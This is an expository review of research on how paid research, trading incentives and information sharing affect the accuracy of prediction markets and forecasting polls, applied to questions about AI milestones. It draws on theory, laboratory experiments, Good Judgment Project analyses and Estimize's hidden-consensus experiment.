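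Ostrovsky proves that in every equilibrium, the price of a separable security converges to the value implied by all the traders' combined information, even if traders try to mislead one another. As long as the value remains uncertain, at least one trader can expect a worthwhile profit from correcting the price, so a wrong price cannot last. He proves this for both market scoring rules and a market with noise traders. For any non-separable security, the price stays wrong in at least one equilibrium for at least one starting belief.

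The deadlock in the two-developer example depends on a coincidence in the probabilities. If the first developer's chance of a release were 60%, the second trader's estimate would be 40% or 60%, depending on what he knew. His trade would reveal his information, and the first trader could then move the price to the correct value. Complete deadlock is therefore unlikely if traders start with arbitrary beliefs, but they may still reach one after several rounds of trading.

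### What happens when research gets cheaper

Research can move traders off a wrong estimate they share, even if it does not settle the question. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2026) adds paid research to Ostrovsky's model with a market scoring rule. In one example, a security is worth 0, 1, 2 or 3, and two traders with different information both estimate 1.5. The true value is 0. The first trader buys a weak signal that lowers her estimate to 1.2. The second trader knows that the value is either 0 or 3, and that she would have stayed at 1.5 if it were 3. He concludes that it is 0 and moves the price there. Her small purchase lets the market combine information the traders already had, and he profits without paying for research.

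Galanis and Mikhalishchev prove that if a security has a different value in every possible state of the world, sufficiently cheap research makes its price converge to the true value, whoever trades and whatever they know at the start. They call such securities generic because two values chosen at random would almost never be equal, so in this mathematical sense the result covers most securities.

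The yes-or-no contracts common in prediction markets are not generic, because they have only two possible values. Galanis and Mikhalishchev show that a security can fail at any positive research cost if it has the same value in two states and a higher value in two others, or a lower value in both. Most yes-or-no contracts fit this description when the traders' information distinguishes four or more states. A yes-or-no contract avoids this failure if only one combination of facts leads to a yes, as when both developers must release a model, or if only one leads to a no. A contract that paid in proportion to the top benchmark score would have more distinct values, but it could still fail if different circumstances led to the same score.

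The price can still go uncorrected when traders are nearly certain, because research then earns them little. Suppose the traders in the two-developer example start with a 98% belief that exactly one developer will release a model, and each still believes this after learning about her own developer. With b at $1,000, research that settled the question would earn an average of $693 if the price started at 50%, but only $98 at 98% and about $8 at 99.9%. Whatever the research costs, it becomes unprofitable if traders start out confident enough. The resulting errors are rare, since a price of 98% is badly wrong only one time in fifty. They matter most to people who use AI markets to judge the chance of an unlikely disaster.

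As research gets cheaper, a market's accuracy can jump suddenly, while a poll improves gradually as each person can afford better research. In the example with values from 0 to 3, nobody buys research when it costs more than a certain threshold, and the market is no more accurate than the average of the traders' answers. Just below that threshold, one trader buys a signal, the other infers the rest from his trade, and the market becomes fully accurate.

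Part of the market's advantage comes from Galanis and Mikhalishchev's choice of comparison, a poll that takes a plain average of one round of simultaneous answers, so people cannot respond to one another. A forecasting website that shows the crowd's forecast and lets people update would give them some of the opportunity to learn that traders have in a market. AI systems are reducing the cost of research, but cheaper research does not always bring an answer sooner. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) report that it can speed up or slow down aggregation, except for securities that have one value in a single state and another value in all the rest.

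### Which assumptions hold for AI questions

These results require the traders' combined information to reveal the security's true value, which it rarely does for AI milestones. In February, even all the world's forecasters together do not know the top score on Humanity's Last Exam on 18 December, because it depends on work that developers have not yet finished. Ostrovsky's result is still useful here, since the price converges to the best estimate from everything the traders know, but errors caused by missing information remain. The assumption fits an imminent release date better, because some people inside the company may know the answer, although the price will reflect it only if one of them, or someone who has learned from them, trades.

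Another assumption is a common prior, which means traders would agree if they had the same information. They can then infer from someone's trades what she has learned. But people disagree about AI progress even when they have read the same papers, so if a price rises from 40% to 70%, other traders may not know whether the buyer has new evidence or has always believed in rapid progress. Siemroth's model doesn't assume a common prior and still produces informative prices, but his traders learn nothing from one another's trades.

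The papers by Ostrovsky and by Galanis and Mikhalishchev also assume that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average profit. This is reasonable for a bet of a few dollars, but less so for the $10,800 that a trader needs in the well-funded market above. A cautious trader there would stop buying before the price reached her estimate, so the price would reflect only part of her research.

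The models also allow unlimited rounds of trading. A benchmark question that stays open for ten months gives active traders many chances to respond to each other's trades, but a market with one trade a week may close before traders have worked out what the others know. Contracts on general AI have decades of trading time, but traders have to wait as long to be paid.

### Trading at once or waiting

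A trader who has finished her research must also decide when to trade on it. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) shows that the best time depends on how her information relates to what others know. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known, and complements if each is worth more.

Suppose two traders test the same model separately. Each test is right 80% of the time about whether the model will reach a target score, and the errors are independent. If the price starts at 50% and the liquidity parameter b is $1,000, the first to trade expects a profit of $193 and the second expects $126. The two findings are substitutes, meaning each is worth less once the price reflects the other, so both traders hurry to trade first.

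Now suppose a contract pays only if a model appears before the deadline and reaches the target score. One trader knows whether the model will appear, and the other knows whether it will reach the score. Each condition has an independent 50% chance, so the price starts at 25%. The first to trade expects to make $216. The second expects to make $347, because she can combine her own information with what the first trade revealed. Their findings are complements, so each trader would prefer the other to go first.

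If the first trader can trade both before and after the second, she will wait. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) proves this two-trader result for the logarithmic rule. Chen and Waggoner extend the analysis to any number of traders and other scoring rules. Under their strict definition of substitutes, traders reveal what they know as early as possible in every equilibrium, while with complements they wait as long as possible.

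Many AI milestones combine several conditions, such as a release date, a level of performance and a maximum price. Experts on different conditions may together know enough to answer the question months before the deadline, while the market price stays where it started. If traders don't reveal their findings until December, the market doesn't help a planner who needs the forecast in March.

A sponsor can encourage early trading by paying less for later improvements. In the example, the trader expects $347 from waiting and $216 from trading early, so waiting stops being worthwhile once late trades earn less than about 62% of the early rate. The sponsor would have to choose the discount without knowing what the traders know. Chen and Waggoner find no general way to design a scoring rule that makes every set of findings behave as substitutes.

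### Spending too much on research

Because only the first buyer of a finding profits from it, traders may together spend more on research than it earns, which is called overacquisition. Suppose the finding worth $128 costs $10, and everyone who buys it has an equal chance of trading first. With twelve buyers, each expects about $10.70. With thirteen, each would expect less than the $10 cost, so no one who knows that twelve others have bought the finding would buy it. The twelve spend $120 in total, and the price is no more accurate than if one person had bought the finding. If a thirteenth trader buys it because she does not know how many others have, total spending rises to $130, more than the profit available.

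The same uncertainty can also leave a finding unbought. If the finding costs $100, a single buyer makes a profit, but two buyers would each expect only $64 back. If neither of two traders knows what the other will do, the balanced strategy is for each to buy with a probability of about 44%. Both then pay for the same finding about 20% of the time, and neither buys it about 31% of the time, even though one buyer would have profited.

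Galanis and Mikhalishchev cite a related 2022 paper by Pavan and colleagues, which shows that as information gets cheaper, traders in financial markets invest too much in it and rely too heavily on their private findings when they trade. Such a market can become more accurate even though the extra accuracy is worth less than the traders spend on it. Traders have also bought too much information in laboratory experiments.

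Research spending is therefore a poor guide to how much new information has entered a price. In the example with twelve buyers, a sponsor could have commissioned the finding for $10 and published it, achieving the same accuracy for a twelfth of what the buyers spent in total. But the sponsor would first have to know which finding to commission, whereas a market also rewards traders for discovering what is worth investigating.

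## Laboratory markets in which information costs money

In a laboratory market, the experimenter knows what information each trader had, what the trader paid for it and what the right price would have been, none of which an outsider can see in an ordinary market. The experimenter draws the asset's value at random, sells signals (clues of known reliability) at a set price, and records every purchase and trade. She can therefore measure how far the market price was from the true value and whether each trader's research paid for itself.

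Suppose an asset pays $1 or nothing, with equal chances. Each signal is a chip drawn from an urn in which two-thirds of the chips are red if the asset pays and one-third are red if it does not. Every red chip doubles the odds that the asset pays, and every black chip halves them. With k more red chips than black, the probability is 1/(1 + 2⁻ᵏ), so six red chips and two black ones give 94%. The experimenter can apply a strict test, checking whether the price reaches 94 cents, or a lenient one, checking whether it moves from 50 cents towards the asset's true value. Much of the apparent disagreement between experiments comes from using different tests.

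### Traders who buy too much

*An experimental analysis of information acquisition in prediction markets* (Page and Siemroth, 2017) examines who buys information in experimental asset markets and whether buying it is profitable. Traders bought more if they started with more to trade, were less averse to risk, had less experience with financial markets, or already held inconclusive information. The effect of starting wealth fits Siemroth's earlier model, in which wealthier traders do more research. The fact that less experienced traders bought more suggests that some of the buying was a mistake.

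On average, traders who bought information lost money once its cost was included. Their purchases and losses did not shrink over time, so there is no sign that they would soon have learned to stop. This overacquisition contradicts the theory that traders buy information only until its cost cancels the expected profit.

Page and Siemroth compare this overspending on information to laboratory contests in which participants together spend more than the prize is worth. The extra spending is wasted if everyone buys the same finding, as in the earlier example with twelve buyers.

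In the experiment, however, prices were closer to the asset's true value when traders had bought more information. Page and Siemroth therefore suggest that prediction markets forecast well partly because traders buy too much information. If they are right, people who read the price benefit from research that traders paid for at a loss.

The evidence for the losses is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Traders chose how much information to buy, so markets with many purchases may have differed from the others in other ways. For example, traders with larger endowments bought more information and could also move the price further. The explanation also assumes that people keep paying for information. Outside the laboratory, traders who overspend run out of money or give up, and the price stops reflecting their research unless new traders replace them.

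Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2025), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, show in a theoretical model that a policy based only on the asset's price and each person's trading volume generally cannot correct both excessive research and excessive trading on it. A policy can correct both if the policymaker can verify who bought information. A sponsor who wanted to discourage this waste could check that if she sold the data herself, but not if she only ran the market.

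### Closer to the truth but still far away

Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2018) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Information (non)aggregation in markets with costly signal acquisition*. They ran six versions of a market with different information costs, and the markets failed to aggregate costly information. Traders who had information traded better, but their gains did not cover what they had paid for it.

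Macrosynergy's *Information inefficiency in market experiments*, a finance blog post with excerpts from the working paper, reports that the experiment had 240 subjects and also varied how many signals a trader could acquire. Traders bought more signals when signals were cheaper and fewer when they could see that others were buying. Their purchases did not fall dramatically with experience. Traders who bought a larger share of all the signals sold in a period made more profit, which suggests that information is worth most to someone who buys it when others do not.

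The price error shrank as traders bought more signals, but prices stayed fairly flat. When the asset's true value was at the top or bottom of its range, prices did not come close to it even in the best-informed sessions.

Although the two experiments reach different conclusions, traders in both spent too much on information, and prices were more accurate when traders had more of it. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* lists both among the single-asset experiments that found substantial mispricing.

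The main difference is the test used. Suppose an asset is worth $0 or $100, and its price is $50 when nobody has information. After traders buy signals, the price averages $60 if the asset is worth $100 and $40 if it is worth nothing. The average error falls from $50 to $40, and the Brier score of a typical price, read as a probability, improves from 0.25 to 0.16. This market passes the lenient test that Page and Siemroth emphasise but clearly fails the strict test of full aggregation. The improvement is useful to a planner, but she would be wrong to read the $60 price as a 60% chance that the asset is worth $100.

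Someone who has seen many such markets could infer more from the price. If prices end near $60 when the asset is valuable and near $40 when it is worthless, a price of $60 is strong evidence that it is valuable. According to the excerpts from the working paper, small price changes can similarly reveal a lot to someone who knows where prices usually settle. Correcting the price this way resembles extremizing and requires a long record of similar markets. Laboratories can produce such a record in an afternoon, but few contracts on any one kind of AI milestone have resolved.

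The designs may also explain part of the difference. Corgnet and colleagues varied the cost of signals between versions, which directly tests how cost affects buying. Some of the factors Page and Siemroth studied, such as experience and risk aversion, are traits people bring with them, so those results are correlations.

Costly information does not always make prices this uninformative. In a laboratory product market where buyers had to pay to verify quality, Kwiatkowski (2025, *Can Price Inform Quality when Verification is Costly?*) found that prices conveyed about as much information as theoretically possible. That limit comes from Grossman and Stiglitz's theory, which says that prices cannot reflect all information when research is costly, so a market can reach the limit and still fall short of full aggregation.

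### How much private information reaches the price

Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, replaced the pass-or-fail test with an estimate of how much of the traders' information the price contains. They used many market experiments with precise records of what traders knew. Shachat and Srinivasan (2022), in *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, describe the approach as a meta-study with structural estimation, which means that it pools the experiments' data and fits a model of how information enters prices.

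Prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of private information. These results are consistent with semi-strong efficiency, in which prices reflect all public information, but far from strong-form efficiency, in which they reflect all private information as well.

A price can reflect only half of traders' information and still be a useful forecast, because accuracy does not necessarily fall in proportion to the information lost. Suppose traders in the urn example privately hold three more red chips than black ones. The odds that the asset pays are then 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If the price reflects only half of this evidence, as though there were one and a half extra red chips, it is 74 cents. The expected Brier score is 0.25 at a price of 50 cents, 0.121 at 74 cents and 0.099 at 89 cents, so half of the evidence produces about 85% of the possible improvement.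 This is a simplified illustration, not Page and Siemroth's model.

Publishing research can make prices less informative, although the estimate also seems to favour it because prices absorb public information so much better. In *Overweighting of public information in financial markets*, Ruiz-Buforna, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2020) released a public signal in a laboratory market and found that traders then bought less information of their own. Prices became less informative, mainly because they reflected the public signal too heavily. A sponsor who publishes a rough estimate of next year's benchmark scores could have the same effect on an AI market, especially if traders expect one another to trade on it.

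### A classic result that did not replicate

Much of economists' confidence that markets can combine information comes from an experiment that Plott and Sunder published in 1988. Participants traded an asset that paid one of three amounts, depending on which of three states had occurred. Some traders learned that one particular state had not occurred, and the rest learned that a second state had not occurred. No trader could identify the actual state alone, but they could by combining their information. In some of these markets, prices moved close to the correct value.

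Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019) point out in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* that the result rested on only a few observations. They repeated the experiment with a larger sample and largely failed to reproduce the result. Their data made it very unlikely that a model in which prices reflect the traders' combined information predicts prices under the original conditions better than a simple model in which each trader uses only what she already knows.

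They then tried a different combination of features from the original design and found robust evidence of aggregation. They conclude that aggregation is fragile and should be expected only in limited circumstances. These traders received their information free, so the cost of research did not cause the failure to aggregate. Even a sponsor who paid for all the research could not assume that the price would reflect the findings.

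### Prices that stop moving

Shachat and Srinivasan observed a more complete failure. They used the urn described above in 37 sessions, each with eight university students. Every student started with five Singapore dollars and five units of an asset that paid S$1 or nothing. The students traded over nine 90-second periods in a continuous double auction, in which anyone can post or accept an offer to buy or sell. They received eight free signals, either one before each period from the second onwards or all eight before the second period.

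The table gives the correlation between trading prices and the best estimate from all the signals released so far. A correlation of 1 would mean that prices revealed that estimate perfectly.

| Who saw each signal | One signal per period | All signals at once |
|---|---|---|
| One trader | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Four traders | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| All eight traders | 0.59 | 0.77 |

When each signal went to one trader and the signals arrived one at a time, prices carried no detectable information. They settled at a level that ranged from about 40 to 89 cents across the eight sessions, and stayed there. Prices often remained at that level in the next market, even though the experimenters had tossed a new coin and drawn new signals. Shachat and Srinivasan call this an informational price cascade.

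The traders did use their signals. Those who saw a red chip ended with an average of 5.9 units and those who saw a black one with 4.1, though individual holdings varied widely. Some traders increased their earnings by using their signals, but there was no aggregate gain.

They could do this because most of the trading had nothing to do with the new signal. About three-quarters of the first trades in each period were between two people who had not seen it. Fewer than half of the informed trader's trades would have revealed her signal, even to someone who knew who she was. For example, if she saw a red chip and bought below the last price, she made a good purchase without giving anyone a reason to raise the price.

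Showing each signal to more traders can weaken the cascade. *Informational price cascades and non-aggregation of asymmetric information in experimental asset markets* (Shachat and Srinivasan, 2011), an earlier version of the study, found that showing each signal to two of the eight traders made no difference, and that prices began to reflect the signals only when four saw each one. Duplicate research may therefore be less wasteful than it looks, because several traders in a double auction may have to know the same thing before the price responds. Under a market scoring rule, however, later buyers of a finding add nothing.

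The traders' small budgets probably contributed to the lock-in. Traders could not borrow money or sell units they did not have, so no one could trade for long against a price they thought was wrong. The experiment is therefore more relevant to AI contracts that people trade directly with one another than to those with an automated market maker, where one well-funded trader can move the price alone.

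### Trading in pairs

In the markets described so far, everyone could see the same prices. In a decentralized market, people trade in private pairs, and information spreads more slowly from one trade to the next. This gives someone who buys information more time to profit from it.

Asparouhova, Bossaerts and Yang (2017), in *Costly Information Acquisition in Decentralized Markets*, tested whether people in a decentralized market would keep paying for information. They ran five sessions with 14 to 18 participants each. A coin toss set the value of a stock. Participants could learn about the toss from a sample of nine balls, drawn from an urn in which two-thirds of the balls had the colour that matched it. A sample of six orange balls and three blue ones meant an 89% chance that the toss had matched orange. Some participants received a sample free. Each of the others had $2 and could bid for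 one of a few more samples in a sealed auction. The experimenters then matched buyers and sellers at random for two rounds of trading, and whenever two people traded, each received the other's information.

The average bid for a sample was $1.24. Participants with a sample earned about $1.65 more from trading than those without one, but the cost of the samples offset roughly all of this gain, so there was no sign that participants bought too much information. The $2 allowance may partly explain this. When few participants had free samples, at least a quarter of the bids were $1.95 or more, so some people might have overpaid if they had had more to spend.

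The theory behind the experiment predicts that information becomes more valuable as more other traders have it. Participants did the opposite, bidding an average of $1.32 when few others had free samples and $1.08 when most did. Traders in the 2018 experiment by Corgnet and colleagues also bought less information when they saw others buying it.

Trading prices missed the stock's expected value by about $2.80 in the first round and by 74 cents less in the second. Some of this improvement came from the market's design, because every trade automatically passed on both traders' information. The stock was also worth more to buyers than to sellers, so both could gain from a trade. In a prediction market, by contrast, one trader's profit is another's loss, and neither has to explain why she is trading.

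Asparouhova and colleagues contrast their result with Sunder's 1992 study of a centralized market, where the auction price of information fell to zero. The informed traders all had the same information, and the market price quickly revealed it to everyone else. Page and Siemroth's traders, however, kept overpaying for information. Whether people keep buying research may therefore depend on how quickly they expect market prices to reveal it.

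Contracts on one AI milestone can also trade on several websites with different users. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025), in *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*, studied laboratory markets split in this way, with intermediaries who could trade across them. The markets aggregated information, but when the intermediaries competed less, this happened only after participants had gained experience.

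### Sharing what someone else paid for

Forecasters also talk to one another, which lets them learn from research without buying it or inferring it from a price. In *Examining the Effect of Social Network on Prediction Markets*, Qiu, Rui and Whinston put 80 students into groups of four. The students in each group estimated a random number with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. Anyone could buy a signal whose error had a variance of 1, for $0.50 in the first round and $1 in the second. Each student received $5 minus the squared error of her estimate and the cost of any signal she bought. In some groups the students could not communicate, and in others they could chat with some or all of the other members. The "market" forecast was the average of the four estimates, with no trading.

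We can use these figures to calculate how much sharing should help. The table shows the results if everyone makes the best use of what they know and connected students share every signal with the whole group.

| Students who buy a signal | Expected squared error of the average, isolated | Expected squared error of the average, connected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
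| 3 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

For the same number of signals, sharing always helps, because each signal improves all four estimates. But it also weakens the incentive to buy. The first signal in a connected group is worth $1.33 to the student who buys it. If a friend will already share one, a second is worth $1.07 to the group but only 27 cents to its buyer, which is less than either price. If four isolated students would all have bought signals and only two buy them once they can chat, the error rises from 0.33 to 0.40.

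The students did free-ride. Each additional connection lowered the chance that a student would buy a signal by about 7.6 percentage points and raised her earnings by about 21 cents a round. In the chat records, nobody lied about a signal. Students received information from about 62% of the people they could talk to, but they rarely heard what those people had learned from others.

Fully connected groups forecast significantly better than isolated ones when signals cost $0.50, but there was no significant difference when signals cost $1. Qiu and colleagues had predicted that sharing would help when information was cheap but that free-riding could cancel the benefit when it was expensive. The evidence is thin because there were only five groups of each type. The $0.50 round also always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison between prices.

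In *Costly Information Acquisition, Social Networks, and Asset Prices*, Halim, Riyanto and Roy tested the same idea in a market with real trading. Communication again led people to buy fewer signals. It increased trading and helped prices reflect the information traders had, but prices were no more informative about the asset's true value. The table shows how a group that talks can use its information much better and still forecast no better, because it has less information. When one connected student shares her signal, the error is 0.67, about the same as the 0.58 for three isolated buyers.

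An AI forecasting site with an active comment section may face the same trade-off. Comments help most when someone would have done the research anyway, for example because a sponsor has already paid for it. If forecasters have to pay for their own research, comments may also encourage them to wait for someone else's.

### What carries over to AI milestones

The laboratory result most likely to apply to AI markets is that a trader can profit from research without the price coming to reflect it. This requires only that other people trade for unrelated reasons and that the informed trader cannot or does not push the price to her own estimate. Both conditions are plausible in an AI market, so a trader's success does not prove that her research made the price more accurate. The size of the laboratory effects is much less likely to carry over.

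Laboratory traders usually know how reliable a signal is, but someone who runs sample problems from Humanity's Last Exam on a current model does not know how well the results predict the top score in December. She could buy too much research because she overrates it, or too little because she cannot tell whether it is any good.

Laboratory signals also take no work to obtain. Traders receive them as soon as they pay, so overacquisition in these experiments means spending too much money rather than too much time. The finding applies more naturally to data subscriptions and computing time than to a week of careful reading, since a trader who readily pays 50 cents for a clue may still be unwilling to spend an evening looking for one.

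The short trading rounds could bias the results in either direction. Prices in Shachat and Srinivasan's experiment reflected private signals better when traders received all of them early, so the longer trading time on most AI questions may help. But a trader in a long-running market must tie up her money for months, and she may have no reason to correct a price if she expects that public news will soon correct it. Laboratory traders can also practise on several similar markets in a row, while many AI questions are asked only once.

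The stakes in these experiments were small. The students in Qiu and colleagues' experiment earned an average of $8.50, and losing 50 cents on a signal would hardly have bothered them. People would probably stop overspending sooner if each piece of research cost $2,000. Traders in play-money AI markets have even less money to gain from good research, so those who do any must have other motives, such as curiosity or reputation.

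Many of the traders were students, and specialists may be better at inferring information from prices. Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter (2021), in *Information Aggregation and the Cognitive Make-up of Market Participants*, found that markets aggregated information significantly better when their traders scored highly on cognitive reflection, the habit of checking intuitive answers before accepting them. But Page and Siemroth's more experienced traders bought less information. A market of AI specialists might therefore use research better but buy less of it, and these experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

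## Research effort and sharing in forecasting polls

Nobody trades in a forecasting poll, so a forecaster's research affects the aggregate only through her own forecast and what she tells the others. Much of the evidence on both channels comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won IARPA's geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Thousands of people answered hundreds of questions for the project, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011.

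### Do harder-working forecasters do better?

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) assessed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of the project's participants made about 199 events over two years. The researchers reported that the best forecasters understood geopolitics better than the rest and saw forecasting as a skill that takes deliberate practice, sustained effort and constant monitoring of current affairs.

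When the project's organisers combined forecasts, they gave extra weight to people who updated often and spent more time on the website, as Atanasov and colleagues describe. But these signs of effort affected the weights much less than past accuracy, which gave the most accurate forecaster 13 to 16 times the weight of the median one. This suggests that signs of effort added little to what the organisers could learn from a forecaster's record.

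None of this proves that effort causes accuracy. People who know a lot about politics may both enjoy reading the news and forecast well. Success may also cause effort, because someone near the top of a leaderboard has more reason to keep going. Frequent updating also helps mechanically, because the project carried each forecast forward until the forecaster changed it. A person who answered in the first week and never returned was still scored daily on the old number months later, when the news had made the answer much clearer.

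The organisers randomly assigned people to training and to teams, but they offered all active forecasters the same reward. Anyone who made at least 25 forecasts received a gift certificate, worth $150 in the first season and $250 in later ones, regardless of how much research they did. To measure the effect of research itself, the organisers would have had to pay a random half of the forecasters to do more of it. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, credit the project's success to talent-spotting, training, teams, elite teams and better aggregation, and do not list payment for research.

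### Bias, information and noise

Training and teamwork can make forecasters more accurate without giving them any new knowledge. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) proposes the BIN model to separate the possible causes of improved accuracy. It uses the example of a forecaster estimating the probability that two flips of a fair coin will both land heads. If she knows nothing else, she should say 25%.

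- If she learns how the first flip landed, she says 0% or 50%. Her forecasts now vary with the outcome, and this useful variation is information.
- If she wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she says 36% when she knows nothing else. This systematic error is bias.
- If she hears the result of an unrelated flip and mistakes it for the first one, she again says 0% or 50%, but the variation has nothing to do with the outcome. This is noise.

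The model assumes that a real event happens if the sum of all relevant evidence, past and future, is above zero. Each forecaster has her own reading of that sum. Bias is the average gap between her reading and the true sum. Information is the covariance between the two, which runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. Noise is the remaining variance in her reading. The model also assumes that she is unaware of her bias and noise, since otherwise she would correct for them.

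Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts that participants made 30 days before each question resolved. To divide the gain in accuracy among bias, information and noise, they replaced the comparison group's values with the better group's one at a time. The result depends on the order of replacement, so they averaged over all six orders. In the table, the three middle columns show how much each change lowered the comparison group's Brier score, and the last column shows information's share of the total reduction.

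| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Information's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for people working alone | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Training for people in teams | 0.18 to 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 11% |
| Teamwork for untrained people | 0.22 to 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 14% |
| Teamwork for trained people | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 21% |
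| Superforecasters against trained teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 19% |
| Superforecasters against untrained people working alone | 0.19 to 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% | 17% |

Noise reduction was the largest part of every gain, and information never accounted for much more than a fifth. The training gave people working alone no new information, which is unsurprising because it was a tutorial on probabilistic reasoning. The result for superforecasters is more surprising, because earlier accounts had stressed their ability to find clues that others missed. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe their success more to discipline than to unusually perceptive reading of the news.

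### What survives averaging

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) used the BIN model in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* to measure how much noise averaging removes. Averaging the probabilities of untrained people who worked alone improved on a typical individual's Brier score by about 0.07 through lower noise, but added bias and lost information offset about 0.02 of that gain. Team members' forecasts contained less noise to begin with, so averaging them removed less. Averaging would therefore have removed some of the noise that teamwork removed from individual forecasts.

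However, the shares in the table understate the value of information to the group, because noise partly hides what a forecaster knows. Suppose forecasters have no bias and half of all events happen. Under the BIN model, raising someone's information from an untrained person's level (0.32) to a superforecaster's (0.60) improves her Brier score by 0.034 if she is as noisy as an untrained person, and by 0.051 if she has no noise. Averaging moves the group towards the noiseless case, so research that adds information can matter more to the aggregate than to the person who did it.

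A higher information score does not necessarily mean that the group knows more. If one team member reads an article and summarises it for eleven others, all eleven become better informed, but the summary adds nothing to what the team collectively knew. Comparisons with superforecasters also mix the effects of talent, teamwork and any extra research, because the organisers chose these people for their accuracy and then put them in teams together.

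Information mattered more as questions neared resolution. In the last few weeks there was more news to find, and teams used it better than people who worked alone. Satopää and colleagues suggest that forecasters are often about equally ignorant at longer range, so most of the gains there come from reducing bias and noise. If the same is true of AI, private research will help more with predicting next month's benchmark score than with predicting when general AI will arrive.

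Nobody could yet estimate the BIN model reliably for AI milestones. The comparisons above used 87 to 191 questions each, and the model assumes that the questions are independent. That was roughly true in a tournament with questions on both bond yields and Arctic sea ice, but questions about AI benchmarks are not independent, because benchmark scores tend to rise together.

### Hiding the crowd's forecast

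Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested directly whether individual and aggregate accuracy can move in opposite directions. They studied Estimize, a website where professional analysts, students and other amateurs forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. Before forecasting, a user could open a page showing the company's past earnings, other users' forecasts and their average, which Estimize calls the consensus. The website recorded which users opened the page.

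Da and Huang first analysed 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements from 2012 to 2015. Users who had viewed the page gave less weight to their own private information. Their forecasts were more accurate, but the consensus was less accurate when more users had looked. But users with little private information may have been more likely to look, so this pattern alone could not show that looking was the cause.

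They therefore ran an experiment with Estimize in the second and third quarters of 2015. For randomly selected stocks, they hid the information on the page from randomly selected users and asked for a "blind" forecast. They matched each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by another user who could see the page. Individual forecasts were more accurate on average when users could see the page, but the average of the blind forecasts was significantly more accurate than the average of the matched ones.

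For example, suppose two people make independent forecasts, each with a mean squared error of 16. Their average has an error of 8. If the second person sees the first forecast and moves halfway towards it, her error falls from 16 to 8. But the average now gives three-quarters of its weight to the first person's evidence, and its error rises from 8 to 10.

The experiment also compared blind and revised forecasts from the same people. As soon as a user had made a blind forecast, the page reappeared and she could revise her answer. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the blind consensus was more accurate than the revised one for ten stocks, less accurate for two and tied for one. If neither were really better, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur about 4% of the time. The results convinced Estimize, which in November 2015 began hiding the consensus from users until they had made a forecast.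 The consensus became more accurate over the following year, though other things may also have changed on the site.

Users were especially likely to neglect their own information when the page included forecasts from influential users, whose pages other people viewed most often. Influential users were no more accurate than anyone else. According to *Following the crowd*, from the Mendoza College of Business, herding did the most damage when influential users forecast early, because later users built on their errors.

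Letting users see one another's estimates did limited harm. *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (Olin Business School, 2019) reports that the Estimize consensus still beat the Wall Street consensus nearly 57% of the time. Estimize also rewarded users for beating Wall Street's accuracy, with points that rose steeply for bold, correct forecasts. This gave users a reason to rely on their own information, so herding could be worse on a site that rewards accuracy alone.

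The experiment changed what users could see, not how much research they did. It shows that a visible consensus can keep existing private information out of the aggregate, but it doesn't show whether paying for more research would add more. Earnings forecasts also suit independent judgment unusually well, because a company's employees and customers may each know something different about its sales. On an AI question, most forecasters may have read the same announcements and know little else.

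### Paying forecasters to beat the aggregate

One small experiment paid forecasters to add to the group's knowledge. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking claims in books, chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe, and spent three minutes on an initial estimate of how accurate each one was. The forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research.

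The organisers recruited the main group of 19 people mostly through forecasting websites and related networks. Each received a base sum plus a payment proportional to how far their forecasts outperformed the aggregate. Van Nostrand then spent six hours judging eight of the ten claims, chosen at random. Nobody knew in advance which she would judge, so the forecasters had reason to work on all ten.

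The average of the group's forecasts predicted her conclusions well. Its logarithmic score was about −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to an event that happens. Her own three-minute estimates scored about −4, which is like giving such an event a 5% chance. The organisers later repeated the exercise with online crowdworkers, who also scored about −4. They were paid about $15 an hour, with $35 bonuses for the best three.

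The gain probably did not cover the cost. Including the value of everyone's time, a group forecast cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. To break even on the organisers' measure, the forecasters would have needed to provide 20% more information than she did, which is hardly possible when her conclusions define the right answer. The method might still be worth the cost if a researcher judged only a small sample of a long list of claims, or if the forecasters' notes saved the researcher time. Van Nostrand estimated that saving at between zero and one hour per claim.

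Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. The organisers offer several explanations, including that the first person to answer was often one of the best and that later forecasters stayed close to the average they could see. If the second explanation is right, the other 17 people added little partly because the site showed them that average, as on Estimize.

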